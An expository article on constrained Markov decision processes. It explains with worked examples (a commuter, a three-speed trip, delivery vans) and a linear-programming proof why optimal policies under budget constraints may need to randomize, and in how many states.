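# Why optimal constrained policies may require randomization

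## Constrained decision problems and the kinds of policy

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a series of decisions under uncertainty in which the decision-maker optimizes one quantity while keeping others within limits. *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan) gives the example of a flight plan that minimizes fuel use while arriving in a given time window and limiting the time in bad weather. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) lists robotics, telecommunications and finance among the fields that use the model, with limits on energy, risk or time.

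Without the constraints, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a subject that dates from the 1950s. For such a process, some optimal policy assigns one fixed action to each state. With constraints, this result can fail, and an optimal policy may have to choose some actions at random. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs, explain that dynamic programming, the classical technique of working with the value of each state, suits problems with a single objective. They consider linear and convex programming usually more natural for problems with constraints.

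### The problem in symbols

An MDP has a finite set of states and, for each state $s$, a finite set of available actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ yields an immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and moves the process to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The start distribution $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(s)$ that an episode (one run of the process from start to end) begins in state $s$.

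The last ingredient is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Discounting can express impatience, but Schmalz and Trevizan point out that it is also equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the process stops at each step, so a discounted process with no fixed end still has episodes. If every policy is certain to end the episode, $\gamma$ can be 1.

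A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. For any function $f$ of states and actions, write

$$J_f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t f(S_t,A_t)\Big]$$

for the expected discounted total of $f$ when the decision-maker follows $\pi$ from a start drawn from $\mu$. A CMDP adds $K$ cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and a budget for each, $b_1,\dots,b_K$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_k}(\pi)\le b_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

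Some formulations reverse the inequality and require further rewards to reach a minimum, as in Tercan and Ozay and the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Multiplying the inequality by $-1$ converts one form into the other.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) uses a journey to work as an example, with the aim of minimizing expected time. A simplified version with money added is a CMDP. At home the commuter can drive to the office, which takes 30 minutes and costs 8 dollars in parking, or walk to the station, which takes 10 minutes and is free. On the platform the commuter can take a taxi, which takes 16 minutes and costs 12 dollars, or wait for the next train. Waiting takes 20 minutes and is free because the commuter has a season ticket, but half the trains are full, and then the commuter is back on the platform with the same choice. The reward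 is minus the number of minutes, the only cost is the money spent, and the budget limits average spending per morning. The commuter eventually reaches the office under every policy, so $\gamma=1$.

The word "average" matters. The budget is an expectation constraint: it limits the mean over many mornings and permits a morning that costs more.

### Kinds of policy

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state. The commuter has three deterministic policies that differ in practice: drive; walk and then take a taxi; or walk and then wait for trains until one has room.

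State-wise randomization assigns each state fixed probabilities over actions, instead of a single fixed action, and draws a new action at each visit to the state. For example, a commuter on a platform might roll a die before every train, hail a taxi on a five or a six, and otherwise try to board. If the train is full, the commuter is still in the same state and rolls again.

A policy can also depend on time or on the history. The rule "Wait for one train, then take a taxi if it was full" prescribes two different actions in the same state, depending on how long the commuter has been there. This rule involves no randomness, but it is not deterministic in the sense above because the state alone does not determine the action. The most general kind of policy assigns a probability distribution over the next action to every possible history.

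A mixture randomizes only once, at the start of the episode. The commuter tosses a coin at home and, depending on how it lands, either drives or follows the walk-and-wait policy for the whole morning. Each episode therefore follows a single deterministic policy, though the commuter uses both over many mornings.

Feinberg and Shwartz warn that these names are not standard, and in particular that there is no agreement on whether a "stationary" policy, one that depends only on the current state, may randomize.

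### Why randomness is unnecessary without constraints

Let $v^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state $s$ onward. The value of taking action $a$ there and acting as well as possible afterwards is

$$q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s').$$

Choosing at random among the actions in $s$ yields a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So a deterministic policy that takes an action of highest value in each state is optimal.

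*The Fundamental Theorem*, from the RL Theory lecture notes, gives the full proof, including the step showing that remembering the past brings no gain. The resulting policy is optimal from every start state. For a commuter with no budget limit, taking a taxi from the platform has value $-16$ and waiting has value $-20+\tfrac12(-16)=-28$, so taking the taxi is better. At home, walking then has value $-10-16=-26$, compared with $-30$ for driving. The best policy is therefore to walk and then take the taxi every morning.

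The argument works state by state, so it does not carry over to a budget that all states share. Money the commuter spends in one state is unavailable in the others, and how much of the budget a state uses depends on how often the process reaches it. The best policy in a CMDP can therefore change with the start distribution, as Tercan and Ozay stress. Solving the constrained problem requires a way to account for all states together.

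### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that each state-action pair occurs:

$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_t=s,\,A_t=a).$$

(Some authors multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to 1.) Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, every expected total is linear in these numbers:

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a),\qquad J_{c_k}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

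Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected costs, whatever the reward and cost functions are.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The process is in state $s$ at time 0 with probability $\mu(s)$, and at any later time it can be in $s$ only by arriving from some state $s'$ after some action $a'$. Weighting the arrivals by the discount and adding them up over time gives one flow equation for each state $s$:

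$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

Schmalz and Trevizan describe the undiscounted version as a network of pipes. One unit of flow enters at the start state, the actions carry it from state to state, and whatever flows into a state must flow out again until everything has drained into the goal. For the commuter, the equation at home requires that driving and walking together receive one unit. The equation on the platform is

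$$x(\text{wait})+x(\text{taxi})=x(\text{walk})+\tfrac12\,x(\text{wait}),$$

where the last term counts the returns from full trains.

The flow equations are also sufficient. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, describe the set of all occupancy measures as exactly the set of nonnegative solutions. To get from a solution $x$ back to a policy, divide:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

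If the process never visits a state, the denominator there is zero and any action can be chosen. To see why the formula works, let $y(s)$ be the denominator, the total flow through $s$. Substituting $x(s',a')=y(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s')$ into the flow equations leaves a linear system in $y$ alone, which has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$. The expected discounted visits to each state under $\pi$ satisfy the same system, so they equal $y$, and the occupancy measure of $\pi$ is $x$. Current research uses the same division in much harder versions of the problem. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), for example, an adversary sets the losses.

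Under the rule "walk, wait for one train, then take a taxi if it was full", the commuter walks once, waits once and takes a taxi half the time, so $x(\text{walk})=1$, $x(\text{wait})=1$ and $x(\text{taxi})=\tfrac12$. The platform equation holds, with $\tfrac32$ on both sides. The expected spend is $12\times\tfrac12=6$ dollars and the expected time is $10+20+8=38$ minutes. Dividing $x(\text{wait})$ and $x(\text{taxi})$ by the platform total of $\tfrac32$ gives the policy of the commuter with the die, who waits with probability $\tfrac23$ and takes a taxi with probability $\tfrac13$, regardless of the clock. The two commuters have the same averages, although the first decides by the clock instead of by chance.

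It follows that, from a given start distribution, every history-dependent policy has the same expected reward and expected cost as some state-wise randomized policy. The same is true of mixtures, for related reasons. We can therefore consider only state-wise randomized policies without losing anything in these averages. Individual episodes can still differ. The commuter with the clock rule never waits for a second train, while the commuter with the die does so on two mornings in nine.

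The occupancy measure also makes the problem easier to solve. If the commuter walks to the station and waits there with probability $p$ each time, the expected journey is $10+(16+4p)/(1-p/2)$ minutes, which is not linear in $p$. The same quantity in terms of $x$ is $10\,x(\text{walk})+20\,x(\text{wait})+16\,x(\text{taxi})$. In general a CMDP becomes a linear program, the task of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints:

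$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad\sum_{s,a}c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le b_k\ \text{ for each }k.$$

### Feasible policies and active constraints

A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget. A feasible policy is optimal if no other feasible policy has a higher expected reward. A constraint is active if the optimal policy uses up that constraint's budget.

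Suppose that the commuter can spend 15 dollars a morning on average. The best policy without a budget, walking and then taking the taxi, costs 12 dollars, so it remains optimal and the constraint is not active. With a budget of 8 dollars, the taxi policy is too expensive, and the best policy is to drive, which uses the whole budget. We can check this by counting each dollar as 2 minutes. Driving then totals 46 minutes, and each of the other two deterministic policies totals 50. Since a deterministic policy is always among the best for a single combined objective, no policy of any kind gets below 46. Spending at most 8 dollars adds at most 16 minutes to the total, so any policy within the budget needs at least 30 minutes of actual travel, which is what driving takes.

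The optimal policy uses up the tighter budget exactly. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a single constraint, this happens whenever every unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget. If some of the budget were left over, we could shift the optimal policy's occupancy measure a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards that of an unconstrained optimum. The result would still satisfy the flow equations, because they are linear, so it would belong to some policy. That policy would have strictly higher reward, and for small enough $\lambda$ its extra cost would fit into the leftover budget, contradicting the optimality of the original policy.

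In both of these commutes, the best policy happens to be deterministic. When it is not, there are three options. The first is to use the randomized policy anyway. The second is to require a deterministic policy and accept the loss of reward; *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal ones. The third is to change the constraint so that it limits the cost of every episode instead of the average. An almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of each episode that can occur, and the stricter anytime constraint limits the running cost at every step. Under either of them, an 8-dollar limit would forbid the 12-dollar taxi, although a commuter who takes it on half of all mornings spends only 6 dollars on average. The choice depends on how much reward each option gives up, how often a single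 episode exceeds the limit, and how well other people can predict the policy's actions and audit them afterwards.

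## Why every deterministic policy can fall short

With a budget of 8 or 15 dollars, the commuter had a deterministic policy that no other policy could beat, but that was partly luck. A smaller problem, with one decision and no chance events, shows how every deterministic policy can be worse than a randomized one.

### A trip at three speeds

Schmalz and Trevizan describe a trip from A to B on which the traveller only has to choose a speed. Each speed uses up fixed amounts of money, fuel and time:

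| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The traveller wants to spend as little money as possible. Expected fuel and expected time each have a budget of 5.

Going slow takes 7 units of time, 2 over the limit. Going fast burns 9 units of fuel, 4 over the limit. Going at medium speed uses 5 units of fuel and 4 of time, so it is the only feasible deterministic policy and therefore the best one, even though its cost of 7 is higher than that of either alternative.

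Now let the traveller go slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. The expected totals are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{money: }& 0.6\times 1+0.4\times 5=2.6,\\
\text{fuel: }& 0.6\times 1+0.4\times 9=4.2,\\
\text{time: }& 0.6\times 7+0.4\times 2=5.
\end{aligned}$$

This policy is within both budgets and saves 4.4 units of money compared with medium, although every trip breaks one of the two limits. The saving comes from options that a deterministic traveller has to rule out. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025) explain in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* that deterministic policies that are infeasible on their own can combine into one that meets the constraints on average. Here, slow trips use less fuel than the budget allows, and fast trips take less time than it allows.

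To check that 60/40 is the best mix of slow and fast, let $p$ be the probability of going slow. Expected time is $2+5p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.6. Expected fuel is $9-8p$, so $p$ must be at least 0.5. Expected money is $5-4p$, which falls as $p$ rises, so the best choice is $p=0.6$.

That leaves policies that sometimes go at medium speed. If each unit of time counts as 0.8 units of money, slow totals $1+5.6=6.6$, fast totals $5+1.6=6.6$, and medium totals $7+3.2=10.2$, so no policy averages less than 6.6. A policy within the time budget uses at most 5 units of time on average, which count for at most 4 of that total, so it spends at least 2.6 units of money on average. It spends exactly 2.6 only if it never goes at medium speed and uses the whole time budget, so the only optimal policy is the random one that goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4.

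The 60/40 traveller has fuel left over and would gain nothing if the fuel limit were removed. A deterministic traveller would gain, because they could then go fast for 5 instead of medium for 7. So a constraint that is not active at the optimum can still make the best deterministic policy worse.

Mixing does not always help, even when each infeasible policy satisfies the constraint that the other violates. Schmalz and Trevizan give another one-decision problem, for a different purpose, with two secondary costs that must each average at most 1. The first action has a main cost of 10 and secondary costs of 1 and 1. The other two actions have a main cost of 1, but secondary costs of 11 and 0, or 0 and 11. Tossing a coin between these two gives an average of 5.5 on each secondary cost, which is above the limit. Mixing in the first action does not make the policy feasible, because the limits allow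 the secondary costs to sum to at most 2 on average. The first action's secondary costs already sum to 2 and those of the other two sum to 11, so any chance of taking either of them puts the average sum over 2. The only feasible policy is to take the first action every time.

### Corners, edges and the budget line

To see when mixing helps, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected totals. With finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies give only finitely many points. The commuter has three policies. With dollars first and minutes second, waiting for trains is at $(0,50)$, driving is at $(8,30)$, and walking and taking the taxi is at $(12,26)$.

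Randomized policies can reach points between the deterministic ones. Together, all the points that policies can reach form the convex hull of the deterministic points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On a flat page, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For both the commuter and the three-speed trip, the hull is a triangle.

The proof has two parts. First, every point in the hull belongs to some policy, because a mixture can pick each deterministic policy with the required probability. Second, no policy has a point outside the hull. If one did, a straight line, or a plane if there are more costs, would separate that point from the hull, and some weighted sum of the totals would be strictly better under this policy than under any deterministic one. That is impossible, because a weighted sum of totals is the expected total of a single combined reward,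 and some deterministic policy is always optimal for a single reward.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) contains this result for discounted totals. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version for long-run averages per step, assuming that no policy splits the process into separate parts that it can never leave. They also show that neighbouring corners of the set of occupancy measures belong to deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state. To reach a point on the edge between two such corners, a policy only needs to randomize in that state.

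A budget adds a straight line to this picture. For the commuter the line is vertical, and only points on it or to its left are feasible. The optimum is the lowest feasible point of the triangle. With a budget of 15 dollars, the line lies to the right of the whole triangle, so the constraint has no effect. With 8 dollars, the line passes exactly through the corner for driving, which is why a deterministic policy was optimal.

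If the budget drops to 6 dollars, the line crosses the edge between waiting and driving at $(6,35)$, three quarters of the way towards driving. The best policy is to drive on three mornings in four and otherwise walk and wait for trains, which takes 35 minutes on average. The only deterministic policy within the budget is to wait for trains every morning, which takes 50 minutes.

The commuter with the die also spends 6 dollars on average but needs 38 minutes. That point is halfway between waiting and the taxi, on the upper side of the triangle. Randomizing helps only when it is between the right policies.

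Between 0 and 12 dollars, the line passes through a corner only at budgets of 0, 8 and 12. At any other budget in that range, every deterministic policy falls short. Similarly, any CMDP with a single constraint has only finitely many deterministic points, so a deterministic policy can be optimal at only finitely many budgets between the smallest that some policy can meet and the one at which the constraint stops mattering. A budget chosen for outside reasons, such as a regulation or a preference for round numbers, would match one of these only by coincidence.

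The three-speed trip has the same geometry in three dimensions. The fuel and time budgets are two planes that cut the triangle with corners at slow, medium and fast. The slow-to-fast edge is feasible for $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6, and the optimum is where the time plane cuts that edge. The medium corner is also feasible, but it is much higher on the money axis.

### Why a price cannot pick out the optimum

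One way to remove the constraints is to give each cost a weight and add the weighted costs to the objective. The result is an ordinary MDP with a single objective, which standard methods can solve. The weights are called Lagrange multipliers, and merging several objectives into one number is called scalarization.

Put a price of $\lambda$ on each unit of time in the three-speed trip, and no price on fuel, since the optimum leaves fuel over. The combined costs are then

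$$\text{slow: }1+7\lambda,\qquad \text{medium: }7+4\lambda,\qquad \text{fast: }5+2\lambda.$$

Slow has the lowest combined cost when $\lambda$ is below 0.8, and fast does when $\lambda$ is above 0.8. Medium never does. As $\lambda$ rises past 0.8, the best policy therefore switches from one that takes too long to one that burns too much fuel. At exactly 0.8, slow and fast tie at 6.6, and so does every mix of the two. Minimising the combined cost therefore gives no reason to choose the 60/40 mix over a 10/90 split, or over going slow or fast on every trip.

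A fuel price would not change this, and neither would any other choice of prices. The combined cost of a randomized policy is a weighted average of the combined costs of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can match the lowest deterministic cost but never go below it. If it does match, every policy in the mix must have that lowest cost too. Schmalz and Trevizan prove that, at the best prices, every deterministic policy that is part of the constrained optimum is also optimal for the priced problem.

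The constrained optimum is also optimal in the unconstrained MDP whose reward includes the constrained quantities, weighted by the best Lagrange multipliers. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the argument that it is therefore enough to find those multipliers and solve the resulting MDP "seriously flawed". If the argument were right, some deterministic policy would always solve the constrained problem, because some deterministic policy always solves the unconstrained one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this error by its usual name, the scalarization fallacy, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*.

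Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each option with probability one third, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings. But if Alice always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win, so she must also play uniformly to prevent him from exploiting her strategy.

In the three-speed trip, imagine that an opponent sets the prices after seeing the traveller's policy. For each cost, the traveller pays the opponent the price times the amount over budget, or receives the price times the amount under budget. The opponent raises the price of time without limit if the traveller always goes slow, and does the same with fuel if the traveller always goes fast. At 60/40, expected time equals its budget, so the price of time makes no difference. Any price on fuel would lose the opponent money, so the opponent sets it to zero. The traveller then pays 2.6 in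 total, and no other policy guarantees a total that low.

At a price of 0.8, the lowest combined cost minus the value of the time budget is $6.6-0.8\times 5=2.6$, which is the true cost of the constrained optimum. The price also narrows the choice to slow and fast, but it doesn't determine the proportion in which to mix them.

Sometimes even the best weights on the constraints determine almost nothing about the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that monitors two regions. From a base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay another step. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step achieves this, with a third of the time in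 each place.

No deterministic policy is even feasible in this problem. An agent that always makes the same choice at the base neglects the other region. (A rule with memory could alternate between the regions without any randomness.) If the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region, three things can happen. With both weights below 1, it maximizes its time at the base. With a weight above 1, it settles in the region with the larger weight and stays there. With both weights equal to 1, it earns the same everywhere, so all policies tie. Those are the optimal weights, and as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, they say nothing about how to find the optimal policy. (The example is outside the assumption that Luo and Pappas make, because an agent that never leaves a region gets stuck in the first one it enters. Results for discounted totals do not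 all carry over to it.)

Even a price of zero can leave a tie. In another commuting example by Schmalz and Trevizan, the traveller can run, which takes too much effort, or take a taxi, which costs too much money. Both take equally long. The unique optimum is to do each half of the time, which uses up both budgets exactly. The best price for both effort and money is zero, because a larger budget for either would not shorten the journey. The priced problem is then the original problem without its constraints, so running every day is also optimal in it.

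The remedy is to apply the budgets again after finding the Lagrange multipliers, as Schmalz and Trevizan do in their algorithm CARL. It first searches for the best multipliers, solving an ordinary unconstrained problem at each step. It then finds all the policies that tie for best under those multipliers, which requires a modified solver because ordinary ones can stop after finding one. Finally, it solves a system of linear equations and inequalities for the proportions in which to mix these policies. A cost with a positive multiplier must use up its budget exactly, and a cost with a multiplier of zero must stay within its budget. For the three-speed trip, this means solving $7p+2(1-p)=5$ and checking that fuel stays within its budget.

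CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, while the best earlier methods solved 808. For each problem it solved, it had to solve an average of only 6.7 unconstrained problems. So prices are a good way to compute the optimum, provided the budgets determine the final mix. Training methods that keep adjusting the prices encounter the same tie, and their policies can swing between the tied options.

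### How large the loss can be

In the three-speed trip, requiring a deterministic policy raises the cost from 2.6 to 7. The loss can be more severe. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test problem with two actions. The first earns a reward of 1. The second earns no reward but contributes 1 to a quantity that must average at least 0.7. The optimal policy takes the first action with probability 0.3, for an expected reward of 0.3. The only feasible deterministic policy always takes the second action and earns nothing.

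An example of Szepesvári's has two states, left and right, and it shows how the loss depends on where the process starts. In the left state the decision-maker can stay or move right. In the right state the only option is to stay. There are two rewards, one to maximize and one that must have an expected value of at least 0:

| Step | Reward to maximize | Reward that must average at least 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
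| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay right | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The process starts on the left with probability $\beta$, which is above 0.5, and otherwise on the right. Let $p$ be the probability of staying when on the left. The two expected rewards are

$$\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta)=1-\beta p \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\beta)-\beta(1-p)=1-2\beta+\beta p.$$

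The first falls as $p$ rises, so the decision-maker wants $p$ as small as the constraint allows. The second is at least 0 when $p\ge(2\beta-1)/\beta$. The optimum is therefore to stay with probability

$$p^*=\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta},$$

which gives an expected reward of $2(1-\beta)$.

There are two deterministic policies. Always moving right would earn 1, the highest reward of any policy, but it violates the constraint because $1-2\beta$ is negative. Always staying is feasible but earns $1-\beta$, which is half of what the randomized optimum earns and the lowest reward of any policy. At $\beta=0.6$, the optimal policy stays with probability $\tfrac13$ and earns 0.8, compared with 0.4 for always staying.

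| Chance of starting left | Best chance of staying | Reward at the optimum | Reward of the feasible deterministic policy | Loss as a share of the best–worst gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 96% |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 11% |

The last column compares the loss, $1-\beta$, with the gap between the best and worst policies without the constraint, $1-(1-\beta)=\beta$. As $\beta$ falls towards 0.5, the loss approaches the whole gap. At exactly 0.5, always moving right becomes feasible and the loss drops to zero. The value of the randomized optimum changes smoothly at that point, while the best deterministic value jumps from about 0.5 to 1. At $\beta=0.51$, randomizing so as to stay just 4% of the time raises the value by almost as much as the gap between the best and worst unconstrained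 policies.

The table also shows why the best policy changes with the start distribution, which never happens without constraints. Episodes that start on the right build up a surplus in the constrained reward, and moves from the left use it up. If fewer episodes start on the right, the surplus is smaller.

If the decision-maker computes the optimum for $\beta=0.6$ but the true figure is 0.7, staying with probability $\tfrac13$ gives an expected constrained reward of about $-0.17$, so the policy is no longer feasible. If the true figure is 0.5, the policy is feasible but earns 0.83 when it could earn 1. Replanning after seeing the start state does not help either. A decision-maker who finds the process on the left then has $\beta=1$, and the answer is always to stay. Ding and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a constrained problem often has no policy that is optimal from all states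 at once.

The optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ does not determine the best probability of staying in the left state. In that state, staying has a combined reward of 0 and moving has a combined reward of $1-\lambda$, so they tie at $\lambda=1$. This value is optimal for every $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, even though the best probability of staying ranges from almost 0 to almost 1.

### Randomized tests in statistics

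Statisticians met the same problem long ago in hypothesis testing. A test uses data to decide whether to reject a hypothesis. The statistician limits the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis and, within that limit, tries to maximize the probability of rejecting a false one. This also means maximizing one expected quantity while keeping another within a limit.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and a statistician can toss it five times and accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly calling a fair coin biased. A fair coin gives five heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{32}$, or about 3.1%, so the statistician can reject fairness after five heads. Rejecting after four heads as well would add $\tfrac{5}{32}$, or about 15.6%, and exceed the 5% limit. The best test without randomization therefore leaves part of the 5% unused, and it detects the biased coin 32.8% of the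 time.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem on optimal tests, the best test also rejects four heads with probability $(0.05-0.03125)/0.15625=0.12$, which brings the false-positive rate up to the 0.05 limit. This raises the detection rate to 37.7%. A statistician who instead assigns a weight to each kind of error and minimizes the expected total never needs to randomize, just as in an MDP without constraints.

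Egon Pearson, one of the two statisticians after whom the lemma is named, expected little objection to randomized tests. Few statisticians use them today.

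## How many states need to randomize

The statistician testing the coin has one constraint and randomizes only when the result is four heads. Similarly, the number of constraints in a CMDP limits how much randomness an optimal policy may need.

An exact answer requires counting actions as well as states. If a policy uses three actions with positive probability in some state, two of them are extra, because a deterministic policy would use only one. The total number of extra actions over all states is called the policy's number of randomizations.

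Suppose a CMDP has finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and at least one feasible policy. Then some optimal state-wise randomized policy has no more extra actions than there are active constraints, where a policy that randomizes among n actions in a state has n − 1 extra actions there.

With $K$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $K$ actions beyond one per state, so it randomizes in at most $K$ states. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. In a problem with a million states and two budgets, some optimal policy randomizes in at most two states.

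### The proof

The proof counts the rows of the linear program. Let $N$ be the number of states. To turn each budget into an equation, add a slack variable $z_k\ge 0$, which is the unused part of budget $k$. The program then has one flow equation for each of the $N$ states and one equation

$$\sum_{s,a}c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a)+z_k=b_k$$

for each of the $K$ budgets, with every $x(s,a)$ and $z_k$ nonnegative. These equations are its $N+K$ rows. Each variable has a column, which lists its coefficients in those rows.

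The program has an optimal solution because the entries of every feasible $x$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which keeps the feasible set bounded. Among the optimal solutions, we take one with the fewest positive variables. The columns of its positive variables must be linearly independent, for the following reason.

If they were dependent, we could change the positive variables in some fixed proportions without changing the total in any row. A small step in that direction or the opposite one would keep all variables nonnegative. Neither step could change the reward, because if one lowered it, the other would raise it above the optimum. So we could move in a direction that shrinks some variable until a variable reached zero. The new solution would still be optimal but would have fewer positive variables, which contradicts our choice.

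A solution is called basic if the columns for its positive variables are linearly independent, and it is a corner of the feasible set. Each column has $N+K$ entries, so at most $N+K$ columns can be independent. A basic solution therefore has at most $N+K$ positive variables.

Suppose first that the policy visits every state, and let $m$ be the number of active constraints. Each of the $K-m$ inactive constraints has some budget left over, so its slack is positive. That leaves at most

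$$N+K-(K-m)=N+m$$

positive variables for actions. Each of the $N$ states needs at least one of them, so at most $m$ are extra.

At most $m$ actions are extra even if the policy visits only $V$ of the $N$ states, but proving this requires a tighter count, because the earlier one includes the unvisited states. An unvisited state has no positive variables. The flow into it is zero and is a sum of nonnegative terms, so no action that the policy uses can lead there. Every positive variable therefore has a zero in that state's row. If we delete the rows of all unvisited states, the columns of the positive variables are still independent, but each now has only $V+K$ entries. The count then gives at most $V+m$ positive variables for actions. Each visited state needs at least one, so at most $m$ are extra. The policy can take any fixed action in the unvisited states, and dividing $x(s,a)$ by the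 total for the state gives its probabilities in the visited ones, which completes the proof.

Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, uses the same independence of columns to find optimal deterministic policies for long-run averages.

A basic solution is called degenerate when it has fewer positive variables than there are rows. This does not affect the proof, which only needs an upper limit. The commuter's problem with a budget of 8 dollars has two states and one budget, so up to three variables could be positive. But the optimal policy is to drive every morning, and only one variable is positive, so the constraint is active without an extra action. Duplicate constraints also leave the limit unreached. If one budget is in dollars and another sets the same limit in cents, both can be active, but their rows are multiples of each other and together allow only one extra action.

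With no budgets, the count again shows that a deterministic policy is enough. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture notes, derives this by assuming that the process can start in any state, so the $N$ rows leave exactly one action for each state. For an inventory problem, the notes then add the constraint that at least 95% of demand be met directly from stock, and infer that at least one state must now use two actions. That is too strong, because the additional positive variable can be the slack, and a degenerate solution has no additional positive variable.

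The proof uses discounting only to keep the expected number of visits finite and to recover the policy from $x$. It also works for $\gamma=1$ if every policy is certain to end the episode, as in the commuter's journey and the three-speed trip. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) also allows policies that may never reach the end, provided these are not optimal. It shows that, under mild conditions and with nonnegative costs, the optimum is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies.

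### The count in the three-speed trip

The trip has one state and two budgets, so the program has three rows:

$$\begin{aligned}
x(\text{slow})+x(\text{medium})+x(\text{fast})&=1,\\
x(\text{slow})+5\,x(\text{medium})+9\,x(\text{fast})+z_{\text{fuel}}&=5,\\
7\,x(\text{slow})+4\,x(\text{medium})+2\,x(\text{fast})+z_{\text{time}}&=5.
\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, $x(\text{slow})=0.6$, $x(\text{fast})=0.4$ and the unused fuel is $z_{\text{fuel}}=0.8$, while the other two variables are zero. Three variables are positive, which is the most that three rows allow. Two of them are speeds, so the policy uses one extra action, matching the one active constraint.

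The feasible set has four corners in all:

| Policy | Money | Active constraint | Extra actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow 60%, fast 40% | 2.6 | Time | 1 |
| Slow 50%, fast 50% | 3 | Fuel | 1 |
| Slow 33%, medium 67% | 5 | Time | 1 |
| Always medium | 7 | Fuel | 0 |

If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner, so the traveller could find the best policy by comparing these four corners. None of them uses all three speeds, because that would take two extra actions and no corner uses up both budgets.

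The last row is another degenerate solution. Always going at medium speed uses up the fuel budget without any randomizing.

### When the bound is reached

A simple example shows that an optimal policy under $K$ constraints may have to randomize in $K$ states.

A delivery van passes through $K$ villages, one after another. In each village, the driver can take the bypass or save a minute by taking the main street. Each village lets the van use its main street on at most half of all trips, on average. The state is the village the van has reached, so there are $K$ states and $K$ constraints.

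If the driver takes the main street in village $k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected saving is $p_1+\dots+p_K$ minutes, and each $p_k$ can be at most $\tfrac12$. The only optimal policy sets every $p_k$ to $\tfrac12$, so it randomizes in all $K$ villages and saves $K/2$ minutes on average. The only feasible deterministic policy takes every bypass and saves nothing.

The extra actions can also all be in one state. Suppose the driver chooses once per trip between three routes: a bypass and the main streets of two villages. Either main street is a minute faster than the bypass, but each village allows the van on at most 30% of trips. The best policy takes each main street with probability 0.3 and the bypass with probability 0.4. Both constraints are active and there are two extra actions, but the policy randomizes in only one state.

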